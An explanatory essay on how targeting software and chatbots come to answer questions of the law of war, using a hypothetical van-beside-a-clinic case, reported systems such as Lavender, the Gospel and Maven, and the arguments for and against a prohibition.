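# AI as an interpreter of legal rules in war and in court, and the case for and against a ban

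## What the law of war asks of an attacker, and who interprets it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort surveillance data, pick out possible targets and rank them. Some of the output in effect answers legal questions, such as whether soldiers may attack a particular person or building, how many civilian deaths would be too many, and how sure an attacker has to be. Courts and public agencies have used software to answer their own legal questions for longer. People disagree about whether a system that gives such answers thousands of times settles what the law means, and what states should do if it does. One camp wants a treaty that forbids the practice. Another thinks machines could apply the law of war better than tired or frightened soldiers do. A third thinks existing law already covers the problem, because governments are responsible for what their forces do with any tool.

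International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs how both sides fight, regardless of who started the war. Most of its rules on attack are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel never joined. Both accept that parts of it still bind them as customary international law, the unwritten law that forms from what states generally do because they believe the law requires it.

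### A van beside a clinic

Suppose two states are at war, and a drone crew from one of them is watching a delivery van. An hour ago, several men loaded long crates into it at a farm. The crew knows that the enemy army has been moving mortar shells in vans taken from local businesses. The van is now stopped beside a clinic, with a driver at the wheel. Does the law of war allow the crew's commander to order a strike?

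The rule of distinction allows her to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Under Article 52 of the Protocol, an object is a military objective if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, but a van qualifies only through how the enemy uses it or intends to use it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of this law, gives nearly the same example in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. A civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while it does so. So if the men have already delivered their shells, the van is a civilian object again unless the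 enemy intends to send it back for more. The Protocol does not define "effective" or "definite". Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar of the law of war, calls the test "very open ended" because an enemy can put any civilian object to military use, even a hospital or a church.

If the driver is a soldier out of uniform, he is a lawful target. If he is a civilian, he is protected "unless and for such time as" he takes a direct part in hostilities, and the treaty does not define direct participation either. Sometimes his protection depends on his intent, which is not visible from a drone. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain keeps his protection, while one who steals them to help the other side loses it for as long as he is taking part.

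Nobody in the crew has seen inside the crates, so the doubt rule is relevant. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as a place of worship, a house or a school. A delivery van probably qualifies, though somebody has to decide that it does. The larger gap is how much doubt is enough. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, points out that the Protocol gives no clear guidance on how certain an attacker must be, and that no clearly established customary rule does either. Neither article contains a figure, so it is unclear whether a commander who thinks it 70 percent likely that the crates hold shells is in doubt.

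The attacker may not target the clinic. It would lose its protection only if the enemy used it, outside its medical work, to commit acts harmful to the other side, and then ignored a warning. Under Article 13, the presence of armed guards or wounded soldiers does not count as a harmful act. Ammunition in the car park is a harder case. The Protocol forbids an army to shelter military objectives behind a medical unit, but if a defender does so, the attacker still has her own duties towards civilians.

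Even if the commander decides that the van is a military objective, proportionality bars the strike if the civilian harm she expects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". That harm includes harm to patients and staff within reach of the blast. The ICRC interprets it to also include indirect harm that she could reasonably foresee, such as the deaths of patients days later because the strike cut the clinic's power. States disagree about how broadly to measure the military advantage. Ten, including Britain, France and Germany, insist on measuring the advantage of an attack as a whole, so hitting the van could count for more if it were part of a larger operation against the enemy's mortars.

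Then she has to compare the two, but there is no common unit for measuring shells and patients. According to Vestner, experts convened by the ICRC in 2016 to clarify the proportionality rule, including the word "excessive", made little progress. Other lawyers heavily criticized an ICRC suggestion that civilian losses have a ceiling, whatever the military gain.

Article 57 adds precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances prevent it, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must attack the one that endangers civilians least. The commander could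 keep watching, use a smaller warhead, or wait until the van is on an open road. But the van may disappear into a garage first, and calling the clinic to warn it might tip off the driver. The ICRC takes "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, considering all humanitarian and military circumstances, so the commander must judge how to weigh them.

### Three questions in one strike

Applying the law to the van involves answering three separate questions, and a tool that is good at answering one may be useless for the others.

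One is whether the strike would be lawful. The commander has to answer that beforehand, on what she knows and could feasibly find out.

Another question, which an investigator or a court asks afterwards, is whether she breached a rule. The proportionality rule concerns the harm she expected, so the outcome does not settle the question. A strike that kills thirty people may break no rule if nobody could have foreseen their presence. If she never tried to verify the target, she may be in breach even though no one died. Criminal guilt requires more than a breach. Under Article 85, launching an indiscriminate attack is a grave breach, and so a war crime, only if the attacker acts wilfully, knows that the civilian harm will be excessive, and causes death or serious injury.

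How much evidence is enough depends on the setting. A criminal court presumes innocence and a commander presumes civilian status, but the commander may act on intelligence that would never support a conviction. If a program estimates an 82 percent chance that the van is carrying ammunition, that figure is evidence. There is no legal determination until someone decides whether 82 percent is enough to meet the legal test.

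### Rules, standards and the edges of words

Lawyers call terms like "excessive" and "feasible" standards because applying them requires judgement in each case. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes the answer in advance. The Protocol contains both. Article 77 includes a rule that states must not recruit children under fifteen into their armed forces, and applying it takes little more than a birth date. Rules are easy to apply and check, but they can give the wrong result in cases their drafters did not foresee. A standard can be adapted to unusual cases, but two honest people may reach different answers.

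The law of targeting relies heavily on standards. According to Vestner, this is because commanders need law that is general and intuitive enough to use in battle, and because states did not want rigid law that would constrain them. The second reason matters for any proposal to make the law more exact, since some of the vagueness exists because governments want it.

Legal rules also leave some cases unsettled. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car counts as one. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and an unsettled edge, where somebody has to choose whether the word applies. He called this "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Better drafting can shrink the edge but never remove it, because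 no drafter can foresee every combination of facts. The word "school" in Article 52, for instance, plainly covers a building full of pupils, but less plainly covers one that has been locked since lessons stopped two years ago. Hart did not conclude that law is whatever officials choose to make it, because most cases fall within the core. A commander facing a column of enemy tanks in an empty desert, for example, has no difficulty interpreting the rule.

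### Who does the interpreting

During an attack, the commander interprets the law. The usual standard is the "reasonable military commander" who acts in good faith on the information available. Vestner notes that this standard leaves commanders and soldiers a wide margin. Two reasonable commanders could look at the same van and disagree without either breaking the law.

Military lawyers advise the commander but do not make the decision. Article 82 obliges states to make legal advisers available to commanders "when necessary", but the government can remove those advisers at will. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth removed senior military lawyers without publicly citing misconduct and replaced the judge advocates general, the top lawyers of the US Army, Navy and Air Force. Human Rights Watch sees this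 as a deliberate weakening of legal oversight. Whatever the motive, the removals are a reminder that human advisers do not interpret the law independently of the government that appoints them.

Governments interpret the law for whole armies through rules of engagement, the directives that tell troops when, where, how and against whom they may use force, and through legal reviews of new weapons. They also publish manuals. The US Law of War Manual is an unusually clear example because the Defense Department changed its position on the doubt rule. *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of commentaries from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the West Point military academy, follows the change. In the 2015 edition, the department asserted that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status for persons or objects. One of its arguments, quoted in another Lieber Institute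 commentary, was that such a presumption would tempt fighters to exploit it and so put civilians in more danger. As late as 2022, an Army legal handbook stated that the United States "has rejected" the presumption for civilian objects.

In 2023 the department reversed itself. The new paragraph, which the Lieber Institute series reproduces, requires commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The treaty text on doubt had not changed. Caroline Krass, then the Department of Defense general counsel, presented the update as clarifying what the law of war requires. A critic in the series described the presumption as a practice "more restrictive" than the law and said the department was now imposing it on everyone. They disagreed over whether the department had interpreted the law or added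 to it, but the new paragraph bound American commanders either way.

Courts review attacks only afterwards, if at all. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. That test provides no measure of what counts as "excessive", and few proportionality cases have reached judgment since.

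The ICRC interprets the law of war, but its interpretations are not binding. Its guidance on the phrase "direct participation in hostilities" is meant to give armed forces usable criteria, and Vestner still describes it as controversial. States together have the most authority, through treaties and custom. One aim of the ICRC's study of customary law was to find where practice could clarify treaty rules that the ICRC thought needed it. How armies treat doubt this year can therefore count towards what the doubt rule is taken to require in twenty years.

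### Two places for a machine

Software can enter the van case in two ways. One is through an autonomous weapon system, a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The ICRC counts landmines and some of the close-in guns that defend ships against missiles as rudimentary examples. Such a weapon fires when its sensors pick up something that matches a "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. A commander who releases one over the town chooses a profile, an area and a length of time, but she does not choose the white van, which may or may not set the weapon off. The ICRC concludes that she must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful. That is very hard where vans and clinics share a street.

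A decision-support system analyses, ranks or recommends, and a person formally decides. Here the commander does see the white van, perhaps as the fourth entry on a list with a score beside it. The ICRC leaves these tools out of its paper on autonomous weapons. The worry about an autonomous weapon is that nobody makes a legal judgement about this particular van at the moment of the strike. A commander using a decision-support system does make that judgement, but the software may already have influenced it.

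Article 57 speaks of "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC takes these words to mean human beings, who must themselves determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that to a machine. The drafters had no reason to spell this out in 1977, so this too is an interpretation, and much of the argument about AI depends on it.

### When interpreting becomes making

In a sermon before King George I on 31 March 1717, *The nature of the Kingdom, or church, of Christ*, Bishop Benjamin Hoadly attacked any church authority's claim to rule on what Christ's laws meant. He argued that whoever has absolute authority to interpret a law is its true lawgiver, rather than the person who first wrote or spoke it.

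Hoadly's remark depends on the word "absolute", because if someone else can correct the interpreter, the original law still constrains the result. Hart took up the remark and added a further caution, using a game with an official scorer. The scorer's ruling may be final, but the players can still say it was wrong, because the scorer is supposed to apply the scoring rule. The game becomes a different one only when "the score" means whatever the scorer announces.

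None of the interpreters of IHL has absolute authority. A superior can overrule a commander, a court can reject a manual's reading, and states can amend a treaty. On Hoadly's terms, then, none of them is the lawgiver, and neither is software that a government can switch off. But an interpreter with far less than absolute authority can still have a great deal of power over what a rule means in practice. It engages in de facto rule-making when it settles that meaning for many cases at once, without formal authority to make law. Three tests identify de facto rule-making.

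- Reach: the interpretation applies to many cases.
- Uptake: people follow it.
- Entrenchment: it is hard to contest or reverse.

The commander's decision about the van fails on reach because, although it is final for the driver, it doesn't settle how the next van must be treated. A law professor's article on the meaning of "doubt" fails on uptake because it may cover every case and still change no one's conduct. The 2015 US manual comes much closer. It covered American operations everywhere, and Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* carries an announcement in which the department calls the manual "authoritative legal guidance" for its personnel. Its record on entrenchment is mixed. The 2015 position lasted eight years, but it was in print, so critics could quote and attack it, and the department eventually dropped it.

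Vestner imagines an armed force that treats 80 percent certainty as the absence of doubt. A commander who privately works to that figure is making individual judgements. If her army writes the figure into software that screens every vehicle in a war, its reach extends to all of those vehicles. The figure's uptake then depends on how often the software's users depart from its recommendations. Its entrenchment depends on who knows that the figure is 80, who can challenge it and how quickly anyone can change it.

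## How targeting software comes to answer legal questions

Software comes to answer legal questions in four ways, some of which look more like engineering than law. First, an army may use a cut-off score, such as 80 percent, to decide who counts as a fighter. It does not have to publish that figure and can leave it in a settings file. Second, a casualty estimate or a preset limit may replace a judgment about whether casualties are "excessive". Third, a program may assess the legal grounds for a strike. Fourth, staff may ask a chatbot whether an act is lawful, or have it draft the report on whether one was. There is a fair amount of public evidence about scores and casualty limits, most of it from Gaza, but little about legal checks and chatbots.

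### A cut-off score decides who counts as a fighter

Software that searches a population for fighters can give each person a score and flag everyone above a cut-off. In an invented example, a city has 100,000 adults, of whom 2,000 are enemy fighters and 98,000 are civilians. The attacking army can set its software to a loose or a strict cut-off.

| | Loose cut-off | Strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|
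| Fighters flagged | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Civilians flagged | 980 | 98 |
| Civilians as a share of those flagged | 35% | 8% |
| Fighters missed | 200 | 800 |

The loose setting wrongly flags only 1 percent of civilians, but because civilians outnumber fighters 49 to 1, that comes to 980 people, more than a third of the list. The strict setting cuts the civilian share to about 8 percent but misses 600 more fighters, who can still shoot at the army's soldiers.

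The doubt rule does not tell the army which setting to use. But if the army attacks people because the software flagged them, whoever picks the loose setting has decided that a 35 percent chance of being a civilian is too little doubt to protect someone from attack. That figure is an average for the whole list, and an officer who knows only the average would not notice that the chance is much higher for some people. Loosening the cut-off adds 1,482 names, 882 of which belong to civilians, so someone whose score falls between the two cut-offs is more likely to be a civilian than a fighter, by about 60 to 40.

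All this matters less if analysts properly investigate everyone the software flags, because then the cut-off only determines whom they look at. Checking everyone on the loose list would take one analyst well over a year at an hour per person, but less than sixteen hours at twenty seconds per person.

The best-known system of this kind is Lavender, which Abraham (2024) described in *‘Lavender’* for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, drawing on interviews with six intelligence officers. They said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned the characteristics of known members and then looked for them in everyone else. In a book, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, suggests clues for a machine like this, such as belonging to a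 WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or often moving house. One Israeli officer said that checking a person flagged by Lavender took twenty seconds.

According to the officers, Lavender marked 37,000 people as possible targets at its peak. The number kept changing because, as one senior officer, B., explained, it "depends on where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". He said that on days when the army ran short of targets, it attacked at a lower threshold, like moving from the strict setting towards the loose one in the invented city. The army did this because it wanted more targets, not because the law or its knowledge about any particular person had changed.

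B. also said that when the army defined an operative more broadly, the machine began to flag civil defence workers and police officers. Another of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the data scientists training Lavender, traced part of the problem to the training data. He said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. The team thereby decided a legal question before anyone set a cut-off, because working for a government that Hamas runs does not by itself make a person a fighter. A stricter cut-off would not fix the mistake, because if the training data treat rescue workers as fighters, the software can give a rescue worker a high score by working as designed.

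The officers said the army approved sweeping use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff checked several hundred of the people the system had selected and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. If that rate held for the whole list of 37,000, about 3,700 people on it were not affiliated. But staff measured the rate in a sample, drawn at whatever cut-off the army was using at the time. At a lower cut-off the proportion of mistakes would probably be higher, as it is in the invented city. The check also measured affiliation with Hamas, and the law may or may not allow an army to attack a given affiliate.

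Officers told Abraham that the only required check on a suspected junior militant was to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed wings have no women in their ranks. B. spent about twenty seconds on each target. Officers did not have to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the software had chosen someone, so the procedure would not catch the error if a militant had given his phone to his brother. B. still defended the approach, because he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

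The IDF, Israel's military, denies most of this. It told the Guardian in writing that it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said the system journalists described was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition. The evidence favours the officers on whether a scoring tool exists. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. The unit had first used it in May 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, though he also insisted that people make the final decisions.

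The lecture cannot show how the army used such software after October 2023. The public evidence on that is anonymous testimony from officers and an official denial. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the officers' claims, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully test them without access to the army's systems. The most important claim for the doubt rule, that the threshold fell when targets ran short, comes from one officer.

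### A number stands in for "excessive"

Israel's other well-known system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), recommends buildings rather than people as targets. The army does not deny having it, and on 2 November 2023 its spokesperson announced that the system produces targets "at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had told an Israeli newspaper that in May 2021 the army's AI generated 100 new targets a day, whereas people had once produced about 50 a year in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, from November 2023, describes what happened to targets after they were generated.

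Five sources told the magazine that the file on each private home listed how many civilians an attack would probably kill. A general directive then determined which files the army could act on. One source said that under "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike every target whose file listed five or fewer expected civilian deaths.

A directive like this replaces the judgement required by the proportionality test with a count of expected civilian deaths, and leaves out the military advantage. Suppose the limit is five deaths. The directive would allow a strike on a courier who carries the occasional message if it would probably kill four neighbours, although four deaths may well be excessive for so small an advantage. It would forbid a strike on a crew about to fire rockets at a town if it would probably kill six civilians, although that strike may well be lawful.

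An army can partly account for military advantage by setting different limits on expected civilian deaths for different kinds of target. According to Abraham's sources, Israel did so. They said the limit for a junior militant was 15 or 20 civilians in the first weeks of the war, and that on several occasions the army approved strikes expected to kill more than 100 civilians alongside a battalion or brigade commander. But the same limit then applies to everyone in a category, so a junior militant who is planting a bomb tomorrow is treated the same as one who has not held a rifle for a year.

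Much more testimony supports the claim that the limits existed. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, Israel's military leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 people in each airstrike. Previously, officers could risk up to five civilians, and rarely ten, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation. The army also lifted a daily limit on how many civilians its strikes could put at risk, Country News reported from the same investigation.

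According to The Forward, the army acknowledged to the Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but maintained that its methods remained lawful. It also told the Guardian that its procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for every target, and that officers do not make these assessments by category. So the existence of limits is fairly well established, and the main disagreement is over what an officer did when a strike fell below one.

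Such a limit can be harmless if it only determines who must approve a strike. The United States for years used "non-combatant casualty cut-off values", which set how many civilian deaths a commander could accept in a strike before a superior had to approve it. The value was zero in some operations and reportedly 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On paper, the values only determined who made the decision, and a commander below the limit still had to weigh the strike and reject it if the harm was excessive. The Pentagon had dropped the values from its doctrine by 2018.

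Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar who has studied how numbers reshape proportionality judgements, thinks the casualty thresholds did more than determine which strikes needed higher approval. One reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. A commander who is told that 20 deaths need no higher approval starts to see 12 as moderate, whatever the target is worth. She also argues that a number draws attention away from precautions, which in her view come first, with proportionality applying only to the harm that remains. A commander who starts from an allowance of 20 may never ask how to reduce the deaths to zero.

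Dorsey traces this habit back to Vietnam, where the US military scored villages on how far it controlled them, using figures that were often subjective or manipulated. She worries that software makes the habit faster and its results look precise. The argument is plausible, but its evidence comes from history and from psychological effects observed in other fields, such as doctors becoming worse at spotting cancer after they used AI. It does not include measurements of what commanders do when they see a casualty figure.

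The Israeli testimony fits her account closely. A., an officer in a targeting room, told Abraham that the army's international law department had never before given such sweeping approval for so many civilian deaths. "In practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist," he said. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, suggested in remarks that Ynet reported that mid-level officers might have read the daily limit as a "quota" of civilian deaths. B. recalled that the limit per strike dropped from 15 to five after a week, which made attacks very difficult when whole families were at home, and that the army later raised it again. Because the limit changed for every junior militant in Gaza at once, it did not come from weighing each strike, though military need may have changed from week to week.

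Estimating expected deaths also involves interpretation. B. said that in the first week officers did not really count the people in each house, because they could not tell who was at home. Nukta, summarising the Times investigation, reported that the army used a "crude statistical model" to assess the risk to civilians. Dorsey notes that the standard tools for estimating civilian harm often omit secondary explosions and longer-term effects. The ICRC reads proportionality as covering such harm if an attacker could reasonably have foreseen it. Using a model that counts only deaths from the initial blast therefore means applying a narrower reading of the law, whether or not the model's programmers know that the question is disputed.

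Software can also settle questions about precautions implicitly. Abraham described a program called "Where's Daddy?", which tracked people on the target list and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family's home. The officers said the army attacked suspected militants at home because they were easiest to find there. Since their children were there too, a lawyer would want to know whether it was feasible to wait until the man went out. A program that sends its alert when he comes in is built on the assumption that waiting was not feasible, or that nobody needed to ask. The IDF rejects the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and says it reviews targets and chooses munitions with nearby civilians in mind.

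### Software assesses the legal grounds for a strike

Scores and limits answer legal questions indirectly. In March 2026 the Guardian reported that the United States had software that answered them directly. *AI is actively involved in the war with Iran* (Booth and Milmo, 2026) describes the system that the American data company Palantir built for the Pentagon. Most of the description concerns finding targets and recommending weapons, but Booth and Milmo add in one sentence that the system "also uses automated reasoning to evaluate legal grounds for a strike".

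This claim would be remarkable if true, but the article gives no source for it. BISI's *Iran conflict as a testing ground for AI warfare systems* makes the same claim but qualifies it with "reportedly", so it hardly counts as independent confirmation.

Much about this targeting software, the Maven Smart System, is now public. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on interviews, official demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents. The system came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over.

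Maven gathers data from drones, satellites and other sources on a single map. The US command for the Middle East was feeding it 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models search the pictures for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each. An analyst can check the label and select the target. Maven then ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, and the user can order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that people used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match a targeting team that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

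The layer above this is a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and can answer questions and draft documents. Anthropic's model Claude has been used for this, though the company and the Pentagon have since fallen out over its contract. An analyst can ask about the battlefield in ordinary English, and the model can look for patterns in thousands of detections or propose courses of action.

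Palantir lists six basic capabilities for Maven: battlespace management, target management, planning and execution, image detection, "machine-assisted disclosure" and generative AI. None of them checks whether a strike is lawful. The closest is machine-assisted disclosure, which helps staff decide what intelligence they may share with allies and includes an LLM-powered library of the relevant policies. That is legal work of a sort, and the Guardian's sentence may be based on it.

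The list's omission of a legality check does not prove that none exists, because CSIS describes the list as nonexhaustive. CSIS also describes Maven Logic, a tool that lets users build and release their own LLM-powered functions without writing code. A headquarters could in principle use it to make a legality check that would not appear on any Palantir list. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's statement to senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", reported by CNN, does not rule out such a check either. It could be true even if a program assessed the legality of every target and a person then authorized the strike. CNN noted that the law makes commanders responsible for their decisions but sets no other explicit limits on where in the process armed forces may use AI.

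The Guardian's phrase "evaluate legal grounds" is also ambiguous. It could mean applying a rule, such as comparing a target's coordinates with a list of protected hospitals, which few people would object to. It could also mean clerical work, such as confirming that the right officer has signed the right form, or the very different task of deciding whether twelve deaths are excessive. The public evidence makes it reasonable to believe that Maven could support some kind of legal check, but not to be confident that it decides whether deaths are excessive.

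Maven can affect legal decisions even without such a function. In October 2019, during the American special forces raid on the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's image recognition detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, retells the account of a survivor, Barakat, who lost an arm. He said that he and his two friends, who both died, were farm labourers going home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

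The software had detected a vehicle, but it had not determined whether the vehicle was a military objective, which was the legal question. Presumably the commander answered that question himself. But he did so in the middle of a raid, after a system for finding threats had drawn his attention to the vehicle. This differs from noticing a car on a road, because he could have relied on the yellow box in place of some of the evidence that the vehicle was a military objective.

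Maven's ranking of weapons raises a related problem. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, users compare options by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel, but Article 57 requires them to choose the means that avoid or minimise civilian harm. A commander can still look for a smaller bomb further down the list, and Maven does show where civilian populations are. But designers who put the fastest option at the top are treating speed as what matters most, which is not the priority the treaty sets. Palantir seems to see the commercial appeal of changing this. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that the company now focuses on civilian protection. If this leads Palantir to include casualty estimates in the rankings, they will also raise the questions about what counts as "excessive" harm.

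The designers' choices will reach many users. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000, extrapolating from 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. NATO allies use it too. *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026) reports that Poland agreed in November 2026 to pay about $300 million for five years' access. Poland has ratified Additional Protocol I and the United States has not, so the two armies could need different settings for the same legal question, but it is not public whether they will have them.

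### Staff ask a chatbot

In the last route, a soldier asks a general-purpose chatbot a legal question. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial chatbots. That month, a user received an answer from a chatbot on the platform that killing shipwrecked survivors would be illegal. The press learned of the exchange from a screenshot.

The answer was right. The Second Geneva Convention protects the shipwrecked, and the US Law of War Manual uses an order to fire on them as an example of a clearly illegal order. But a case this clear is a weak test, because it concerns what in Hart's terms is the settled core of a rule, where anyone who has read the manual should get the same result. The screenshot is also a poor record. It may not show what the user typed beforehand or what instructions the platform gave the model, and it cannot show whether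 rewording the question would have changed the answer. It also gives no sign that anyone acted on the advice.

The van beside the clinic would be a harder case for a chatbot, partly because the law is vaguer and partly because a chatbot with no other source of information knows only what the user tells it. One officer might type that an enemy van loaded with mortar shells has stopped near a clinic. Another might type that men put some crates into a delivery van an hour ago and nobody has seen inside them. Both descriptions are honest, but the first officer has already resolved the doubt about the van while writing the prompt, so the chatbot could apply the doubt rule perfectly and still be no help.

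Other projects are aimed at military lawyers. The US Air Force has one on AI for legal advisers, and LEGAID, a project in Amsterdam, is developing AI assistance for military legal work. Neither is evidence that an AI model has advised on a real strike. A lawyer is better able than a platoon leader to notice a bad answer, and many of the uses a lawyer would have for such a tool are harmless, such as finding the right paragraph in a long manual.

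Software can fail even at finding the right paragraph. A model trained on US manuals from different years could give a commander the position on doubt that the Pentagon abandoned in 2023, and state it as confidently as the current one. A lawyer who specialises in targeting would catch the error, but the lawyers most likely to rely on an assistant are those who do not specialise in it or who have many other targets to review in little time.

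Asking a chatbot to draft the report on a past strike raises a different problem. An investigator needs to know what the commander expected and what she could feasibly have found out. The records may show what she expected, but they often omit what she could have found out, because nobody logs the drone pass they did not order or the phone call they did not make. If a model drafts its report from the targeting system's own files, and those files show a score of 82 and an approval two minutes later, it can easily write that the commander relied on the available intelligence. But the investigation is meant to determine whether a score of 82 was high enough and whether two minutes was long enough. A human investigator can make the same mistake, but she can also interview the people involved.

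War crimes investigators have too much video, a problem much like the one that led to Project Maven. Witnesses to the war in Syria recorded far more than investigators could watch. The VFRAME project trained image-recognition software to search such footage for cluster munitions, weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area, so that people could concentrate on the clips most likely to contain them. To reach a legal determination, someone still has to establish where the weapon fell, who fired it and what they were aiming at.

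Evidence software also uses a cut-off, but a miss has the opposite effect from one in targeting, where the missed fighter survives. If evidence software misses a clip, perhaps nobody ever watches it, and the attacker may escape a case that should have been brought. A strict cut-off saves investigators time but harms victims whose evidence was blurred or badly lit.

Software that monitors a ceasefire would involve a more delicate version of the same choice. Suppose an agreement bans "offensive operations" and a network of microphones picks up explosions. Some will come from attacks, and others from engineers clearing mines, soldiers training or one side firing back. Whoever decides which sounds the software counts as breaches is interpreting the agreement. If the count for one side reaches 200 in a week, the other side may cite it as grounds for going back to war.

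## The case for a prohibition

People who want a prohibition disagree about what is wrong with letting software answer legal questions. Some think a machine's legal determination has no authority even when it is correct. Others object only to determinations that nobody can explain or take responsibility for, an objection that better software or procedures might one day meet.

Armies already apply the law through rules that people fix in advance. A no-strike list, for example, names hospitals, refugee camps and other places that crews may not attack. Hardly anyone wants to abolish these lists, so an argument against machines is too broad if it would also rule out the lists.

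### The law gives the duty to people

The ICRC argues that only people can judge whether an attack is lawful, because states and armed groups are abstract entities and so the law of war works only through what people decide and do. On this view, a machine can carry out technical tasks, but a person has to judge whether a van, for example, is a military objective and whether the machine's work was good enough to rely on.

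On this view, the law requires a commander to judge for herself whether a target is lawful, however accurate her software is. Similarly, a student who is required to write an essay does not meet the requirement by submitting someone else's, even if it is better. If software correctly concludes that a van is full of shells and a commander fires without considering the matter, she may have hit a lawful target, but she has not made the judgment the law requires.

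The ICRC's argument is weakest where it moves from who has a duty to how that person must perform it. A taxpayer has a personal duty to file a correct return but may use software to work out the figures. Similarly, Article 57's phrase "those who plan or decide" does not plainly rule out a commander who decides by adopting a program's conclusion. The ICRC has stronger support in the article's duties to verify a target and to call off an unlawful attack. These demand effort and continuing attention, so they are more like a student's duty to write her own essay than a taxpayer's duty to file a return.

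Even so, the ICRC accepts that software can do much of the verifying. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, notes that some states already use computers to estimate civilian casualties and that commanders treat the result as one source of information. Such outputs "can inform but must not displace the need for legal determinations". This argument therefore supports a ban on attacks that no human has judged, but not a ban on a machine reaching a legal conclusion before the human does.

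The same reasoning also excludes some rules that people write. The ICRC holds that instructions issued before an attack are never sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel the attack continues. It also rejects classifying objects as military objectives in advance, except to some extent for things like tanks and warships. An order to hit every delivery van north of the river would therefore be unacceptable, whether a general or a program wrote it. So would "Collateral Damage 5", if officers treated it as the whole proportionality judgement. A no-strike list is acceptable because it only removes options. A crew that obeys it must still decide whether it may attack anything else, and the danger is that the crew will treat a building's absence from the list as permission to attack it.

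The ICRC also doubts that machines can apply the rule of distinction, which it says requires "context-specific and values-based assessments" that cannot be entirely reduced to a formula. A soldier putting down his rifle to surrender and a soldier about to shoulder it may look much the same to a sensor. If an army released large numbers of weapons that could not distinguish the two, the weapons might keep striking soldiers who were already wounded or surrendering, and the army could be breaking the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

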